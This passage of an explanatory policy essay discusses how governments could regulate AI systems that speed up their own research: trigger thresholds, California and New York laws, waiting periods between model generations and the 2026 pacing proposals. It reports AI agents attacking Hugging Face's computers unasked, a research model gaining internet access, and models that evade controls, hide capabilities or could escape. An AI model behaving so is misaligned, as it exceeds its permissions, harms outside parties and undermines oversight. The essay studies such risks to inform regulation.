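| AGI clause | At first OpenAI's board, later a panel of experts | Yes | No |
| Windfall clause | Auditors | Yes | No |

The conditions that outsiders can check best are about profit, which an Alder would produce but a Birch might never have time to report. The stop-and-assist promise is the only one that could slow a race before the outcome is known, but OpenAI, itself a competitor, would be the sole judge of when it applies. OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chance of building AGI, which is easier than estimating whether that AGI would then set off an intelligence explosion. A promise meant to address such an explosion would need a condition tied to the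 feedback loop, such as the generation time or the share of each model's gains that reaches the next one, and outsiders would need access to the laboratory to check it.

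## Choosing rules and duties when projects cannot be sorted with confidence

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft binds only those two companies. A government that wants precautions from every laboratory has to write rules before anyone knows which project is a Birch. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time they understand the harms, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct easily and finding ways to learn soon when a decision was wrong, rather than always acting early.

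Self-improving AI could shorten the time between those two stages to less than a legislature needs to pass a bill. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on automated AI research, argues that the automation will probably not come as one recognisable event and will happen almost entirely out of public view. Outsiders may therefore miss a large acceleration in AI, just as a bystander may not be able to tell a sports car passing at 200 miles an hour from one passing at 300.

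Acting earlier is not always better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those dangers. He thinks current models show enough of their faults that an extra year or two would be useful.

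### Four triggers and the errors they make

A rule's trigger is the measurable fact that makes it apply. Legislators and AI companies mostly choose among four: the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, the model's test results, and AI's share of AI research or its effect on the speed of that research.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A company can estimate training compute before training starts, and would find it hard to fake. But a compute threshold covers a huge model that only writes advertising copy, and it misses a company whose agents do AI research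 using a model that somebody else trained.

A compute line also gets weaker over time. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as the 2026 estimate for all of model development suggests, the same drop will take one year. A software explosion would speed this up further, so a fixed line would fail soonest when regulators most need it.

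Revenue is easy to audit but, like profit, is a better sign of an Alder than of a Birch. California and New York use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that made its first sale in January 2027 could not meet the revenue threshold until 2028, by which time a three-month loop would have run four times.

Test results are a more direct guide to the danger, because they show what a model can do. OpenAI urged Congress in September 2026 to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But a model's score depends heavily on the software around it. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI can improve an existing open model, Clark reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1 per cent without special software and 44.7 per cent inside a research system built by the start-up Intology. A regulator who set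 the threshold at 40 per cent and tested the model by itself would have exempted it.

Someone also has to choose the tests and the passing scores. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an earlier OpenAI proposal because OpenAI had described in detail how federal law should override state law, but had said much less about thresholds, methods of measurement and the institutions that would do the assessing.

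The automation of AI research is the trigger closest to the feedback loop. No law described here uses it, but the large laboratories have written versions into their own safety frameworks:

- **OpenAI (April 2025).** A model is "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if the company makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months.
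- **Anthropic (October 2024).** The upper threshold is two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, within one year.
- **Google DeepMind (September 2025).** One threshold is AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate as a result of using AI. Another is a system that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

Companies revise these documents often, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. Any threshold based on observed speed also takes effect only after progress has already sped up. If OpenAI waited for four months of fivefold progress, it would have made 20 months' worth of progress before the rule applied. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by including a superhuman scientist as an alternative threshold, which it could test for earlier.

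| Trigger | When a regulator can know it | Harmless projects it covers | Dangerous projects it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Large models that play no part in AI research | Efficient models, and research agents built on someone else's model |
| Revenue | After the year's accounts | Any successful Alder | Start-ups, and companies that keep their systems to themselves |
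| Tested capability | After training | Models that score well but don't speed up research | Models that do better with other software, or that hide what they can do |
| Automation of AI research | After researchers have used the model | Laboratories where research gets harder as fast as AI improves | Companies that count in a way that suits them |

### What the law requires in late 2026

California's law has two tiers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Any developer that trains a general-purpose model above the compute line, or starts to, must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and publish a short report on each new model it releases. A developer with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any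 assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

Those summaries are the part of the law most relevant to a feedback loop, but they may not reveal one. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or other serious crime without human supervision, or escaped its developer's control. A loop can amplify for months without any such incident, so a company could file an accurate summary that never mentions it. The law also applies only to models designed for general use, so it might not cover a system trained purely to design AI.

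The legislature foresaw some of this and wrote into the law that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that California might then need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as starting with transparency to gather evidence for later rules, which is close to what Collingridge advised. Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California's choices will matter elsewhere too.

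New York has followed California with its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act will require developers to file disclosures, publish risk documents and report incidents. The state's Department of Financial Services will write and enforce the detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

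California has also begun to prepare for outside audits. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI and another that requires a register of AI auditors by 2029. Later that month he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

Congress has passed no comparable law. In December 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In September 2026 he and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"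 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

### What a $410 million computing contract buys

Recursive, the self-improvement start-up that had about 25 employees when Dina wrote about its Amazon contract, shows how these triggers work in practice. How many operations the contract buys depends on the price and speed of the chips, which the following calculation assumes:

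1. At $2 per chip-hour, $410 million buys 205 million chip-hours.
2. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip-hour provides 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.
3. The whole contract therefore buys about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Recursive would cross California's compute threshold if it spent about $139 million training one general-purpose model. It would then have to report safety incidents, but the duties reserved for large developers would apply only if its revenue exceeded $500 million. The $650 million it raised from investors doesn't count as revenue. Below the revenue threshold, Recursive would not have to send the state summaries about internal use, even though its main business is using AI internally to improve AI. If it never released the model, it would not have to publish a report on it either.

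Recursive could also stay below California's line. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs. If Recursive did the same, those runs would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU's line but less than a third of California's. If it started from an open model, its own training might take far less, and California appears to count only computing the developer itself uses. The result also depends on the assumed price and speed of the computing. At twice the price and half the speed, the whole contract would buy about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, not enough to cross California's line.

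An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have handled this case better. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A $139 million training run would have met both conditions. The final version follows California, and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that a $500 million revenue requirement replaced the thresholds based on computing costs. Legislators could fix both laws by putting a developer in the upper tier if it exceeds either the revenue threshold or a threshold for spending on computing, which is visible as soon as the company signs the contract, before the model exists.

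### Duties from cheap to costly

A trigger doesn't have to bring every duty into force at once. The more a duty costs a harmless project, the stronger the evidence should be before a regulator imposes it:

| Duty | Cost to an Alder | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A few hours | A large computing contract, or AI research among the project's outputs |
| Reporting of internal use | Some staff time every quarter | The company's systems help to build its next model |
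| Outside testing | Weeks of work, and the risk of leaks | AI carries out whole research tasks, or nobody outside can check the company's claims |
| Review before a model helps build its successor | A delay in each generation | The new model is clearly better at AI research than the last, or has cheated or evaded controls |
| Speed limit | Slower progress in every generation | Progress has sped up because of AI, or generation times are shrinking |
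| Pause | The whole programme stops | Strong signs that the loop amplifies and that staff can't control it, or a serious incident |

To register, a company would say who controls it, how much computing it has bought and whether its systems work on AI. The regulator would then know whom to ask later, without having to judge whether the project is dangerous.

Reports on internal use should cover the quantities in the feedback loop, such as generation time and the share of AI's proposals that reach the next model. Every laboratory that uses AI to build AI, including Alder, could reasonably be required to file them. Several years of reports would show whether the loop was getting stronger, which a single bad quarter could not prove.

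Outside testing lets the regulator check those reports. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes a June proposal in which Amodei called for mandatory testing for several dangers, including automated AI research. Companies that pay for their own evaluators might choose lenient ones, so Anthropic suggested that somebody rate the evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

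Most existing reviews come before a model's public release, which is too late for this purpose because the model may already have spent months working on its successor. The start of that work is the one point every generation has to pass, so a review could take place just before it. Reviewers could check whether staff understand the changes the model makes, and whether anyone can undo them.

A pause is the hardest duty to justify, because its benefits depend on how people use the time. A regulator who orders one should state what would end it. Otherwise the company can't know what to fix, and the regulator may find it politically easier never to decide.

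### How a waiting period changes the loop

Amodei's favoured speed limit is a waiting period in which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Like a long training run, a wait slows an amplifying loop without stopping it. How much it slows the loop depends on how fast the loop was to begin with. The table shows how many trips round the loop a laboratory could make in a year, using 75 days as the middle of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends:

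| Length of one trip without a wait | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 4.3 |

The 14-day wait eliminates about one in seven of the slow laboratory's trips around the loop, but more than half of the fastest laboratory's. The 75-day wait limits even the ten-day loop to about four trips a year, roughly what the 90-day loop completes with no wait. This is useful to a regulator who can't tell Alder from Birch, because the same rule slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. Like any minimum generation time, the wait also rules out a vertical asymptote.

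Ord mentions another kind of speed limit, a cap on how much capability may rise each month. Such a cap would limit large jumps as well as frequent ones, but everyone would first have to agree on a scale for capability. A waiting period only requires the regulator to track dates and define what counts as a new model.

A laboratory might split one big upgrade into a series of small ones and claim that none of them meets the definition of a new model. It could also keep improving the software around the old model during the wait. A regulator could address the first problem by measuring the total change since the last review. The second problem is partly a benefit, because ordinary research doesn't have to stop.

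A long enough wait also gives evaluators time to find problems. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing research acceleration. A 14-day wait is less than a fifth of that, while a 75-day wait is about the same length.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also proposed that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

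Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. First, AI's help with research had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

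Anthropic has begun to follow the plan voluntarily, but with a shorter wait. It will keep each new frontier model from working on its successors for 14 days, and may lengthen the period later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and over 100 staff moved to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). The company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

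OpenAI has gone further in one respect by stopping some work. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the rules OpenAI has adopted since then. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release. They must also write a safety case, an argument from evidence that the model is safe enough for the next step.

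A September white paper has support from several companies. According to Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton. They say an intelligence explosion is far from certain, but they want governments to see how far AI research is automated and to have ways of slowing it down.

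Critics have attacked the pacing proposals for several reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei runs the company that is currently winning. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks its strategy draws other companies into a race to superintelligence, but he agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws.

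David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules that are supposed to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. The charge is stronger against mandatory testing, which could protect the leaders because Anthropic can easily pay for audits and evaluators while a company with 25 staff would struggle to. It is weaker against a waiting period, which mostly hurts the company with the best new model and gives its rivals time to catch up.

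Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 from everyone. A sceptic can say that Anthropic is asking others for a sacrifice it won't make. But the gap is also expected under the models of racing, since a company that waits alone loses ground without making the world much safer. Either way, voluntary waits are likely to stay short.

According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks told the companies in September that they were free to slow down by themselves, and argued that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of approvals. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Liability has advantages for most AI products because a court can examine what happened instead of having to predict it. But it works badly against an intelligence explosion. A model that a company uses only for its own research has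 no customers who could sue. After a fatal intelligence explosion there would be no court, and the shareholders Miller describes already ignore that outcome.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject both the status quo and policies built around an imminent superintelligence. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. If they are right, most of the work is outside the laboratories, in places such as hospitals and software firms. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, so their advice doesn't depend on sorting projects correctly.

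### Too broad or too narrow

The best objection to broad rules is that nearly everyone who obeys them will be running an Alder. Many compliance costs are the same for companies of any size, so they burden small companies most. One full-time compliance officer at Recursive would be 4 per cent of the staff. Newsom vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024 because it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately accounting for whether the model was used in high-risk settings. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's new audit laws because companies could face different rules in different places.

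This is a good argument against broad tests, waits and pauses, but a weak one against broad registration, because a company that can sign a $410 million contract has the resources to fill in a form about it. Governments can also avoid asking for the same report twice. For example, SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal rule on safety incidents if that rule is at least as strict as its own.

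The best objection to narrow rules is that the project that matters may not look like the ones legislators had in mind. An assessor in 2018 would have passed the first GPT. A rule covering only today's largest companies would miss a small start-up with a better method, and a group of laboratories that amplify only together. The harm from missing one Birch could outweigh the benefit of all the paperwork the rule saved.

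Combining triggers answers part of both objections. Take two triggers with invented error rates. A compute trigger covers 70 per cent of the projects with Singularity potential, an automation trigger covers 60 per cent, and each also covers 10 per cent of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| A duty applies if the project meets | Projects with Singularity potential covered | Harmless projects covered |
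|---|---|---|
| Either trigger | 88% | 19% |
| Both triggers | 42% | 1% |

A regulator should therefore impose light duties, such as registration, on projects that meet either trigger, and consider heavy ones, such as a speed limit, for projects that meet both. Registration would then reach most of the dangerous projects and place a small burden on about a fifth of the harmless ones. A speed limit would burden hardly any harmless projects. It would also miss more than half of the dangerous ones at first, but most of those would already be on the register, and the regulator could extend the limit to them as evidence came in. In practice, the two triggers would miss some of the same dangerous projects, so registration would reach fewer than 88 per cent of them.

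No set of triggers will detect a company that hides its work or a state that ignores the rules. Protecting whistleblowers helps with companies, because an employee can report an unregistered project, but it does little about a foreign government.

### Measures worth having under either error

Some measures, such as better security, are worthwhile whether the regulator has mistaken an Alder for a Birch or the reverse. Anthropic's 18,000 fixes make it harder for criminals to break into its systems even if its next model is ordinary. If the model is a Birch, the fixes also make it harder to steal and may make it harder for the model to escape.

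Incident reports are also useful whether or not an intelligence explosion ever comes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did damage without one, and other laboratories could learn from what went wrong. Governments also need staff who can read such reports and judge a laboratory's test results. These staff could help regulate AI in medicine or finance if no explosion ever came, and nobody could train them in the few months after one began.

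Clark summarises 23 "low-regret" ideas from the think tank IFP for dealing with automated AI research. They include better information about the research, technology for verifying what laboratories are doing, investment in resilience, and preparations for international cooperation. All of these make reasonable sense whichever way a project is misjudged. Another of IFP's aims, extending America's lead in AI, is harder to defend as low-regret, because a longer lead makes the world safer only if the leading companies use some of it to slow down. If they don't, it could bring a Birch sooner.

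Resilience takes time to build, which limits it as a defence against a fast explosion. Software firms can patch their products more quickly and health agencies can stockpile protective equipment, but neither can do several years' work in one. A waiting period between generations of AI systems would give them more time to prepare for each step in capability. The argument for resilience therefore partly supports speed limits, although supporters of one often present it as an alternative to the other.

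Although a pause itself fails the test, because stopping an Alder wastes money and delays useful products, the ability to pause passes. OpenAI says a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which would help with any runaway agent, however ordinary. The company resumed training after its autumn pause of eleven days, so the pause was the kind of decision Collingridge recommended, one that people can reverse without much loss if it proves wrong.
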